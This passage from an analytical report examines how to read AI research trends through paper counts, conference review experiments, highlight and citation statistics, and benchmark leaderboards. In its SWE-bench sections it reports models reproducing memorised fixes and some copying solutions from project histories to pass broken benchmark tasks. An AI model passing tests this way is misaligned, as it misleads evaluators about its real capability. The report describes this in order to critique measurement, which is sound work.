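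China's lead over the United States shrinks as the measure becomes more selective, and the United States leads in the most-cited papers and in models. China's lead in papers is probably real, even though 39% of the papers have no known country. The United States would overtake China only if its share of those papers were about 27 percentage points larger than China's.

The two model counts come from the same chapter. The PDF uses a copy of Epoch's database from 12 February 2026, while Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter gives larger numbers without explaining the change. The web figures appear to be newer, because Epoch keeps adding past models to its database and the page also gives a different figure for GPT-4o's water use, which suggests that somebody revised the text after making the PDF. An analyst should cite 59 and 35 as the latest totals but use the PDF for breakdowns by company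 or sector, which add up to the PDF's total of 95. The ratio between the countries is about 1.7 in both versions.

The number of notable models is a rough measure of capability. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, and a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, having historical significance or being highly cited. The last criterion makes the count depend partly on research attention, though it is supposed to be independent of it. The count is also higher for companies that release many models. OpenAI accounted for 19 of the 50 American models in the PDF, and without them the United States would lead China by only 31 to 30.

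The comparison is strong evidence that paper counts cannot rank countries by the models they produce. It is weaker evidence that unpublished research causes the mismatch, because American companies may also have more money and compute. The AI Index finds that American models have used more compute than Chinese ones, but it cannot confirm this for recent years because American developers no longer report how much they use.

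### Work that is public but has not passed peer review

Some of the most influential documents on language models are publicly available but never appeared in conference proceedings. OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), a report it posted on its own website but not on arXiv, so counts of conference papers and arXiv preprints both miss it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the power law that links loss to compute. It appeared on arXiv but never at a conference, so a count of conference papers misses it too.

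Gnewuch and Ruas give two later examples, the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 report gives test results but not the model's size or training method, which OpenAI withheld. An analyst therefore needs to check separately whether a report is public and whether it explains the method. The analyst would overstate secrecy by treating GPT-2 as unpublished, and understate it by treating the GPT-4 report as a full account of the model.

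Public reports are fairly easy to find. An analyst can list the works that conference papers on a method cite most often and see which are missing from the collection. The missing reports belong in a separate list, because one report may describe the work of hundreds of people, and counting it as one more paper among several thousand would hide its importance.

### How methods still become known

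Developers who release a model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) reveal part of their method even if they write nothing about it. Anyone who downloads the model can see how its layers are arranged, which formulas they use and whether it is a mixture of experts. The weights do not directly show which optimiser the developer used, what text the model was trained on or how reinforcement learning was applied. An analyst can therefore check whether any open-weight model uses the SwiGLU activation function, but usually needs a report from the developer to learn whether it was trained with the Muon optimiser.

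This evidence is also uneven across countries. The July preprint found that Chinese start-ups publish more papers than American ones, and leading Chinese companies have embraced open models. Moonshot AI, for example, released the weights of Kimi K3. The best-documented recent models therefore come largely from Chinese developers, and an important method used only by the closed American laboratories could be missing from all of them.

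People also carry knowledge between institutions. Houssard cites research showing that 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI go directly into industry. They mostly take university knowledge into companies, but knowledge can also move the other way, since 38% of the 1,988 company authors whom Loisel and colleagues identified also held a post at a university or research institution. Staff who change employers can spread a method without publishing it, although a confidentiality agreement may limit what they can say.

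### Bounding the missing share

Nobody has measured how much machine learning research stays unpublished, but an analyst can calculate how much it could change a result. Suppose that a fraction u of all work is unpublished, that the method's share of published work is s and that its share of unpublished work is q. Then

true share = (1 − u) × s + u × q.

Reinforcement learning accounted for 6.1% of the papers at the five conferences in 2025. If a fifth of all work were unpublished, the true share would be 4.9% if none of that work concerned reinforcement learning and 24.9% if all of it did. That range is too wide to be useful, so the analyst has to justify a narrower range for q, the share of unpublished work that concerns reinforcement learning. If companies were at most three times as interested in the method as published authors, q would be at most 18.3% and the upper limit on the true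 share would be 8.5%.

It is often more informative to ask how much unpublished work would overturn a conclusion. Suppose researchers published everything in 2024, and 30% of the work they withheld in 2025 concerned diffusion models. Withholding only about 6% of all work in 2025 would then account for the fall in diffusion models' published share from 11.8% to 10.6%. The growth of language-model papers from 3.9% in 2022 to 18.8% in 2025 is much harder to explain this way. For the true 2022 share to have been 18.8%, at least 15% of all work that year would have had to be unpublished, even if all the unpublished work concerned language models.

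The same reasoning applies to adoption. Suppose an analyst could check for a method only in models with public training code, and that all 15 models outside the unreleased group of 80 had usable code. If 5 of those 15 used the method, then between 5 and 85 of the 95 notable models (5% to 89%) would use it. Technical reports and open weights narrow this range by letting the analyst check more models. Anyone making a claim about what "most frontier models" use should therefore state how many models they could examine.

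Existing data would also allow a more direct test of whether companies withhold work. Coakley and colleagues published their affiliation label for every paper, and Khanbayov and Kurban published their topic labels. Both collections cover NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2017 to 2024, so an analyst could calculate a method's share separately for papers with and without company authors. If the share dropped suddenly among company papers but kept rising among the others, the companies might have started to withhold their work on the method, or they might have lost interest in it. To tell which, the analyst would need to check whether the companies' later models still used the method.

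## Reading acceptances, orals and awards

Orals and awards are informative about a topic only if a second set of judges would have made the same choices and the chosen papers later proved important. Analysts often treat a conference programme as a ranking, and some people take a topic's many orals and awards as a sign that its methods work, because the field's best judges seem to have approved of it.

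### Who chooses the highlights

Conference chairs, not the referees who score papers, choose which papers become highlights. At NeurIPS 2021, area chairs recommended a grade for each paper and could propose it for an award. Senior area chairs and the four program chairs who ran the review then chose the orals and spotlights. The program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, explain in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the choice also depended on factors other than scores, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

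Reviewer scores leave a lot of room for judgement in choosing orals. For NeurIPS 2025, Paper Copilot lists average scores on the six-point scale of 4.83 for orals, 4.66 for spotlights and 4.25 for posters. But the lowest-scoring oral averaged 4.00, below the poster average, and the highest-scoring poster averaged 5.30, above the oral average.

Broad interest is a sensible criterion for choosing talks, but a paper can meet it without improving anything. One of the award papers that NeurIPS (2025) lists is about whether reinforcement learning gives language models any new reasoning ability. It would be a mistake to count that award as evidence in the method's favour.

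The number of highlights also jumps when organisers redesign the programme. NeurIPS had 55 orals in 2021, 184 in 2022 (NeurIPS, 2022) and 67 in 2023. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* list 86 orals in 2024, 213 in 2025, and 223 in 2026, when ICLR had no spotlights. According to *The Publication Choice Problem* (2025), the highlighted share of CVPR papers rose from 11.9% in 2015 to 32.0% in 2016, when the conference added spotlights alongside orals.

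Dividing a topic's highlights by all highlights from the same year removes the jump, but the grades still aren't equivalent, because an oral was much easier to get in 2022.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who judges a paper. In 2014 the program chairs randomly selected about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two independent committees. They split the referees between the committees at random but assigned the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise.

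Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and the two disagreed on 43. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 37.5% of them, compared with 26% in the experiment.

The chairs returned to the data seven years later. With so few accepted papers in the test, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, put the share that a second committee would have kept anywhere from 38% to 62%. They also looked for the source of the disagreement by splitting every referee's score into three parts:

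score = quality that all referees see + this referee's general leniency + this referee's own opinion of this paper.

The referees' shared view of a paper and their individual opinions varied by almost the same amount (variances of 1.28 and 1.27), and leniency varied much less (0.24). So once the chairs had corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other referees didn't share. In a simulation with three referees per paper and that much subjectivity, a second committee accepted a little over 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Adding referees raised this figure, but each extra one helped less.

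In the larger 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues again chose a tenth of the submissions at random. They gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of referees, then split these people at random between two copies of the paper. No senior area chair handled both copies, and nobody on either committee knew that a second copy existed. The results cover the 882 papers still under review when authors first saw their scores.

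The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35.1%. The committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, and on average 50.6% of the papers accepted by one were not accepted by the other. Reviewing had apparently not become noisier since 2014, even though NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions as it did that year.

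The two committees agreed less on highlights than on acceptances. One chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights, the other chose 25, and they agreed on 3. The table counts every accepted copy and shows the other committee's decision on the same paper, so a paper that both accepted appears twice.

| Grade from one committee | Copies | Other committee: highlight | Other committee: poster | Other committee: reject |
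|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Spotlight | 48 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| Poster | 347 | 22 | 148 | 177 |

The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 highlights (48%) and 51% of the posters. Whether one committee had made a paper a highlight or a poster therefore barely helped predict whether the other would accept it.

The committees' disagreement about acceptance only partly explains their disagreement about highlights. Of the 99 papers both committees accepted, one committee highlighted 16 and the other 12. They agreed on three, and would have agreed on about two if each had picked its highlights from the 99 at random.

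The orals may be an exception. The other committee accepted all six as posters, and if each had a 50% chance of rejection, that would happen about once in 64 tries. Six papers are too few to be sure, but they fit the idea that a committee reserves its top grade for papers with no serious weakness.

Much of the disagreement was mild. When the program chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other's. In more serious cases, one committee had found a wrong proof or a close predecessor that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a spotlight, because it considered their flaws fatal.

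The chairs asked authors to respond to both sets of reviews, but some answered only the more favourable set, which may have added to the noise. Fifty papers had author comments only on the higher-scoring copy. Only two of those papers were accepted, so the effect on the totals was probably small.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also compared the committees' agreement with chance at several levels of selectivity. At the actual acceptance rate, the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected was 35% lower than chance would give. If the conference had accepted only orals and spotlights, the share would have been 8% lower. Stricter selection made the outcome more arbitrary, but people who give more weight to an oral than to a poster assume the opposite.

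### What the noise does to a topic's share

The effects of chance on individual papers largely cancel out over a whole topic. If referees' quirks are unrelated to the subject, each topic gains about as many papers by chance as it loses, so its share of acceptances is right on average. With the 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025, chance would move a topic's share from a true value of 10% by less than one percentage point.

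Highlights are so few that chance matters much more. If each one is an independent draw, the standard error of a topic's share is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the topic's true share and n is the number of highlights. With 55 orals and a true share of 10%, this is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 55), or about 4 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which here means between 2% and 18%. In papers, a topic that deserves five or six orals will often get anything from one to ten.

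Comparing two years is harder still, because both shares are uncertain:

standard error of the change = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Suppose a topic's true share rises from 10% to 15%, with 55 orals each year. The standard error of the change is 6.3 points, so the observed rise would have to exceed 12 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That would happen only about one time in eight. To detect the rise four times out of five, an analyst would need about 680 highlights in each year.

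Including spotlights makes a change easier to detect. With them, NeurIPS had 387 highlights in 2024 and 765 in 2025, which would have given roughly a 70% chance of detecting a five-point rise between those years. But the analyst then relies mostly on spotlights, the grade on which the 2021 committees disagreed most, and the conference doubled their number in a single year.

Picking out the fastest-rising topic makes it even easier to mistake luck for a trend. If twenty topics each have a true share of 5%, each will get two or three of the 55 orals on average. But in a typical year about one of the twenty will get six or more by luck, and a commentator looking for the year's breakout topic will pick that one.

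Awards are too few for any such calculation to be useful. Synced's *NeurIPS 2022 announces its outstanding main track papers* (2022) reports thirteen Outstanding Papers, so a single award changes a topic's share by almost 8 percentage points. A topic with a true share of 10% would win none of the thirteen about one year in four.

The formula treats highlights as independent, but they are not quite. A topic's share of highlights will vary less than the formula predicts if chairs try to cover many subjects, and more if a few chairs share an enthusiasm. Random selection also pulls that share towards the topic's share of accepted papers, whatever the merits of its work. The 2021 committees agreed on highlights hardly more often than chance among the papers they both accepted, so a topic's share of highlights is probably largely its share of accepted papers with added noise.

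### Whether highlights predict influence

Committees might choose different papers and still all choose important ones, if there are many important papers to choose from. Citations are the usual test of importance, but they measure a paper's influence on other researchers, not whether its method works.

Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores of all 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 with the logarithm of their citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so the scores did not detectably predict which accepted papers would be influential. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but clearly above zero. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

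They concluded that the review was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The contrast may be slightly overstated, because accepted papers all scored fairly high, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. But highlights are chosen from that same narrow group, so the result applies directly to them.

Two other answers from the referees correlated more strongly with later citations. Referees in 2014 could mark a paper as likely to have a major impact, and the average mark had a correlation of 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25, the highest of the three. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that referees feel sure about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also attract more citations.

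Authors seem to know better than referees which of their papers will matter. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023 to rank their own submissions, and received rankings from 1,342 authors covering 2,592 submissions. Their citation results cover the 16 months after the conference opened and use the 1,527 submissions that they could match exactly in the Semantic Scholar database.

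Among accepted papers, those that their authors ranked first averaged 27.4 citations and those ranked last averaged 13.8. The accepted papers with each author's highest final review score averaged 25.6 citations and those with the lowest averaged 17.6, a gap that could be due to chance. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice. Its final review score was 5 out of 10, lower than those of their other submissions, and the conference accepted it only as a poster.

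A small number of very successful papers produced most of the difference in averages, since the median first-ranked paper had 8 citations and the median last-ranked paper had 6. Su and colleagues stress that 17 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations were the first choice of at least one author. But the sample has 797 authors and 1,527 papers, so up to about half of all the papers were somebody's first choice, and about 11 of the 22 would have been by chance. Also, 14 of the 22 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions, and Su and colleagues do not show that the difference between 17 and 14 is more than chance variation.

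Authors may also promote the papers they like best. To check for this, Su and colleagues removed self-citations and looked at the first two months after the conference opened, when first-ranked papers already had more than twice the citations of last-ranked ones. This rules out promotion at the conference as the cause of the gap, but not promotion of the preprint months earlier.

Self-rankings suggest that the information needed to pick influential work exists and that referees were missing some of it. They don't show which topics are rising, because each author compares only their own papers. Su and colleagues reported that ICML would use self-rankings in its decisions for the first time in 2026, so ICML highlights from 2026 onwards may differ from earlier ones.

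Unlike the evidence above, a personal website, *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), compares orals with posters directly, using citation counts from Google Scholar.

| Conference | Median, orals | Median, spotlights | Median, posters | Mean, orals | Mean, spotlights | Mean, posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 23.5 | 15 | 12 | 453 | 84 | 122 |
| NeurIPS | 54 | 13 | 14 | 390 | 193 | 110 |
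| ICML | 48 | 24 | 6 | 213 | 67 | 90 |

Orals have more citations than posters by either measure. Spotlights do not consistently have more citations than posters, and at two of the three conferences their mean is lower.

The means are nearly useless because a few papers dominate them. The paper that introduced the Transformer, a NeurIPS spotlight in 2017, has 184,033 citations on the site and accounts for more than a third of the NeurIPS spotlight mean. BRACIS, a small Brazilian conference, is an extreme case. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that papers nominated for awards there averaged 26.0 citations and other papers 5.1. Without one nominee, a paper on a language model for Portuguese, the nominees' average was also 5.1.

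The medians are also flawed. The site pools all years, so the mix of old and new papers differs between grades. It also records −1 citations for NeurIPS papers from 2025, apparently as a code for missing data. If the medians include those entries, the spotlight median is lowered most, because about a quarter of the NeurIPS spotlights on the site are from 2025, compared with a sixth of the posters.

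An older study found much the same for computer vision. *Citation impact analysis of research papers* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2014) compared orals and posters at four meetings from 2011 and 2012. Orals had more citations on average and a larger proportion of highly cited papers. But among highly cited papers, orals did not necessarily have more citations than posters.

Highlighting also attracts citations, since a talk advertises the paper to thousands of people. *The Publication Choice Problem* attributes the extra citations of CVPR's highlights to the highlighting, but the same gap would appear if the chairs had picked better papers.

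Evidence from physics helps separate the effect of publicity from that of a paper's importance. *Physical Review Letters* chooses its cover images mainly for their looks, while experts write commentaries on papers they think are important. According to *Does Publicity in the Science Press Drive Citations?* (2021), a place on the cover is associated with at most 1.5 extra citations a year, and an expert commentary with about 44 extra over five years. Publicity alone therefore seems to add few citations there. An oral at a machine learning conference probably brings more attention than a journal cover, so its effect may be larger, but nobody appears to have measured it.

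### The grades of famous papers

An analyst who followed only highlights would have missed some famous papers. The grades and citation counts in this table come from the same personal website.

| Paper | What it introduced | Conference | Grade | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | The Transformer applied to images | ICLR 2021 | Oral | 62,867 |
| GPT-3 | A very large language model that learns tasks from a few examples | NeurIPS 2020 | Oral | 47,439 |
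| DDPM | A training method that made diffusion models practical | NeurIPS 2020 | Poster | 23,050 |
| LoRA | A cheap way to adapt a large model | ICLR 2022 | Poster | 14,155 |
| InstructGPT | Training a language model on human preferences | NeurIPS 2022 | Poster | 13,970 |
| Chain-of-thought | Prompting a model to write out its reasoning | NeurIPS 2022 | Poster | 13,586 |

An analyst should confirm each grade on OpenReview, the platform where these conferences run their reviews, before relying on it. Paper Copilot links to an OpenReview record for four of the six papers, but not for GPT-3 or DDPM. The two NeurIPS 2022 grades are the least certain. Paper Copilot has no breakdown by grade for that year, even though the conference had 184 orals. It also lists the paper on Imagen, Google's image generator, as a poster, although that paper won one of the thirteen Outstanding Paper awards. "Poster"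 may therefore be the site's default for 2022, and the official grade of the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, still needs to be checked.

Six hand-picked papers prove little, so a fairer test is to take the three most cited papers that the site lists for each conference, ICLR and NeurIPS, in each year from 2019 to 2024, leaving out NeurIPS 2022. That gives 33 papers, including one withdrawn from ICLR. Sixteen were orals or spotlights, or the equivalent in 2023, when ICLR used different names.

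Highlights make up between a tenth and a fifth of accepted papers at these conferences in most years, so the most cited papers were roughly two to five times as likely as ordinary ones to have been highlights. Some of that advantage comes from the attention that highlighting brings. Even taken at face value, highlight status does not help much in judging a single paper. If 1% of accepted papers become that influential, a highlight has a 2% to 5% chance of doing so. Someone who read only highlights would also have missed half of the most cited work.

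### Taste and venue

Random noise widens the margin of error around a topic's share of highlights, but a preference shared by the judges biases the share itself, and pooling more years of data does not remove that bias.

Some preferences concern the kind of idea. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), which classified 999 orals and 2,820 spotlights, found that orals more often combined a new formulation of a problem with a new way of representing the data. Orals that joined ideas from several fields were also common. A small improvement to an existing training recipe does neither, though some improvements of this kind have held up when re-tested in language models.

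Conferences also differ slightly. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) tagged papers by the kind of move they make. At ICML, 56.2% of papers question an assumption in earlier work, against 52.4% elsewhere. At ICLR, 20.6% build a known structure of the problem into the network's design, against 16.2% elsewhere. Differences of about four points could easily explain a small gap between topics but are unlikely to explain a large one.

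*The Publication Choice Problem* says that NeurIPS often prefers methodological and theoretical work for its spotlights, and that such work gets fewer citations than applied papers. The weak citation record of spotlights may therefore come partly from a different selection standard, not only from poor predictions of impact. Either way, the preference for theory distorts the picture for an analyst who wants to know which methods are improving.

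Referees also have personal stakes. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) found that referees at ICML 2020 and the economics and computation conference EC 2021 gave higher scores to submissions that cited the referee's work, by a similar amount at both. This could favour established topics, since a paper on an old subject has more potential referees whose work it can cite.

The best evidence that leading conferences can be slow to take up a new subject comes from deep learning. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR in 2013 as a conference for it. NeurIPS and ICML dated from the 1980s, and their committees had made their careers with other methods. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) compares ICLR's topics with those of the two older conferences, using 22,651 papers from NeurIPS and ICML (2003–2022) and 5,163 from ICLR (2013–2022).

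They extracted ten keywords from each abstract with a standard formula that favours words used often in one text and rarely in the others. For each year, they measured the gap between every ICLR topic's frequency at ICLR and its frequency at the older conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The gap shrank over the decade. The 50 topics most underrepresented at the older conferences relative to ICLR became more important there, until their importance was similar at all three.

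An analyst watching only NeurIPS and ICML would have underestimated deep learning in its early years, and part of the rise they saw later would have come from these older conferences catching up with the field.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether the older conferences changed because referees became more receptive or because authors began sending the same work to all three. ICLR may also have moved towards the others as it grew. The older conferences had not rejected such work entirely, since the 2012 image recognition paper that started the boom appeared at NeurIPS.

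A second result suggests that acceptances lagged behind influence. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, and measured how closely each year's papers resembled the same person's earlier work. Researchers who stayed closer to their old subjects published more papers at these two conferences. After 2013, however, their papers ranked lower in citations, by roughly 2 percentile points for every 10 points of extra similarity on a 100-point scale. The association is modest and may not be causal, because researchers chose whether to change subject. Still, researchers could keep getting papers on an older topic accepted while interest in those papers fell.

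An analyst assessing a young method should therefore look at the newest specialised conference as well as the famous venues. These studies cover all accepted papers, and nobody seems to have tested whether the lag is longer or shorter for orals and award-winning papers.

### The case for expert judgement

Defenders of highlights can fairly answer that agreement between committees is the wrong standard. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. When judges will inevitably make mistakes, it may even be better if they make different ones, so that no kind of paper is rejected every time. If there are more good papers than slots, two committees can highlight different good papers and both be doing their job.

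Chairs also have the referees' comments on proofs and experiments, which citation counts don't reflect. They can promote a sound paper on an unfashionable subject, whereas citations go disproportionately to crowded topics. They also decide within months, while citations take years to accumulate. Some evidence supports the selection of orals, as opposed to spotlights. Orals had higher median citations at all three conferences, and a second committee also accepted six orals from 2021.

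Highlights are worth reading as the considered opinions of a few well-informed people about particular papers. Counting them is a reasonable way to check whether a topic gets more than its size would predict. Suppose that a conference highlights 14% of its accepted papers and accepts 300 on the topic. We would expect 42 highlights on the topic, and chance alone would usually produce between 30 and 54. A count of 60 would suggest that the chairs thought unusually well of the topic, or that they shared a taste for it. Repeating the calculation at another conference with different chairs would help to decide which.

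Pooling several years of orals gives a more precise estimate of a topic's share. NeurIPS chose a total of 260 orals in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. If a topic's true share is 10%, its observed share would likely fall between about 6% and 14% in the pooled sample, compared with 2–18% in a single year. But the pooled figure spans five years, so it can't show when interest in the topic began to rise.

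## Reading benchmark leaderboards and comparing them with highlights

Highlights reflect what a few judges thought of a paper. Leaderboards rank systems by their benchmark scores, which measure capability more directly than any count of papers or talks. But each score is for a whole system, so an analyst who wants to credit a method needs to know what the benchmark measures, who submitted the entry and what else changed between entries.

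### What lies behind an entry

| Measure | What it scores | Who supplies the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Share of 500 real software problems that a system fixes | Often the developer, when it releases a model |
| Chatbot Arena | How often people prefer a system's answer to a rival's | Users vote, but developers choose which models to enter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | How few actions a system needs to solve unfamiliar games, compared with people | The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test |
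| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability, estimated from many benchmarks | Epoch AI's own tests, other leaderboards and developers' reports |

A new leaderboard entry usually differs from its neighbour in several ways, with more compute, different data, several new methods and a new harness (the software around a model during a test). Suppose last year's system scored 50% and a new one with an added method scores 62%. The old model scores 56% in the new harness, and a version of the new model trained without the method scores 59%. The harness then accounts for about 6 of the 12 points and the method for about 3. Leaderboards seldom include those two extra runs, so readers can easily credit the method with all 12.

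### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and beating a strong rival raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

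Each rating is the model's true strength plus some chance error, so choosing the highest rating favours lucky versions as well as good ones. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about 21 points each, imply a standard error of about 11. If a developer entered 10 identical copies and published the best rating, luck would add about 17 points on average, or about 22 with 27 copies.

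LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, though elsewhere in their paper they give about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated versions arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as users keep voting on the released model. It also points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from this kind of chance variation.

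Selective publication is also a problem when the versions really differ. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. The programmer Simon Willison replies that vendors can still enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, which hides how well they are doing at building useful ones. Analysts of methods also lose information, because a developer may try a method in 26 versions that fail and publish only the one that succeeds.

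Developers can also train on prompts they collect from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena responds that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

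Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena is defending its product. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena plans to label the model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. Analysts can take a similar precaution by ignoring ratings from a model's first weeks.

### Faulty and leaked questions

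SWE-bench Verified gives a system the description of a real software problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. The system passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which could mean that the methods were stalling or that something was wrong with the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One test, for example, requires a function name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests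 checked for features that weren't in the description.

About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best systems were already close to the practical maximum. The slow gains were therefore poor evidence that coding methods had stopped improving.

Models can get past that ceiling if they have seen the answers. The problems come from public code, which developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models about the benchmark, and all three reproduced some of the original fixes or details of the problem statements word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that it knew from the software's release history but that the problem description did not specify.

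OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a second audit, software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken.

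The leading system's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of broken ones and 482 by the higher. The system must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' higher count. Some broken tasks have lax tests that accept incomplete fixes, but the two reviews found only about 30 and 69 of those. In the other cases, the system must have guessed, remembered or copied a hidden requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

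OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so outside confirmation matters. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The comparable figures from OpenAI's two reviews, excluding tasks faulted for lax tests, are 23% and 25%.

An analyst can reduce the effect of leaks by comparing systems on questions written after their training ended. If a benchmark has a published audit, recalculating the scores without the flawed questions is also worthwhile.

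### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it in September 2026, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

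ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the other harness, where scores are too close to 100% to show much difference. So even an experiment that changes only one setting of one model can lead to opposite conclusions about whether that setting matters, depending on the harness.

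Comparisons between models are easy to get wrong when the scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web acknowledges having published too, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the gain in that harness was 55 points instead of 92.

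Sol's score had also depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the hidden reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its models train with them and its products use them. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare developers because it gives everyone the same interface, but it now reports both results.

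A fixed harness is usually better for judging a method because it removes one difference between entries. However, it can handicap a method that depends on something the harness discards, as it did with Sol's reasoning. When a method has scores from both a fixed harness and another one, an analyst should compare each score with earlier scores from the same harness.

Published papers often omit details needed to interpret benchmark results. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among full-text articles on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

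### When a benchmark runs out of room

A benchmark separates systems only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off for a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures precisely, but only near that level of difficulty. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range of ability, but its results are noisier because it has fewer questions at each level. A benchmark saturates when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate the best systems. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years.

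Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They took 1,079 curves of record scores, each with at least five records over at least a year, and grouped them by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 levelled off early and 241 stalled before a sudden jump.

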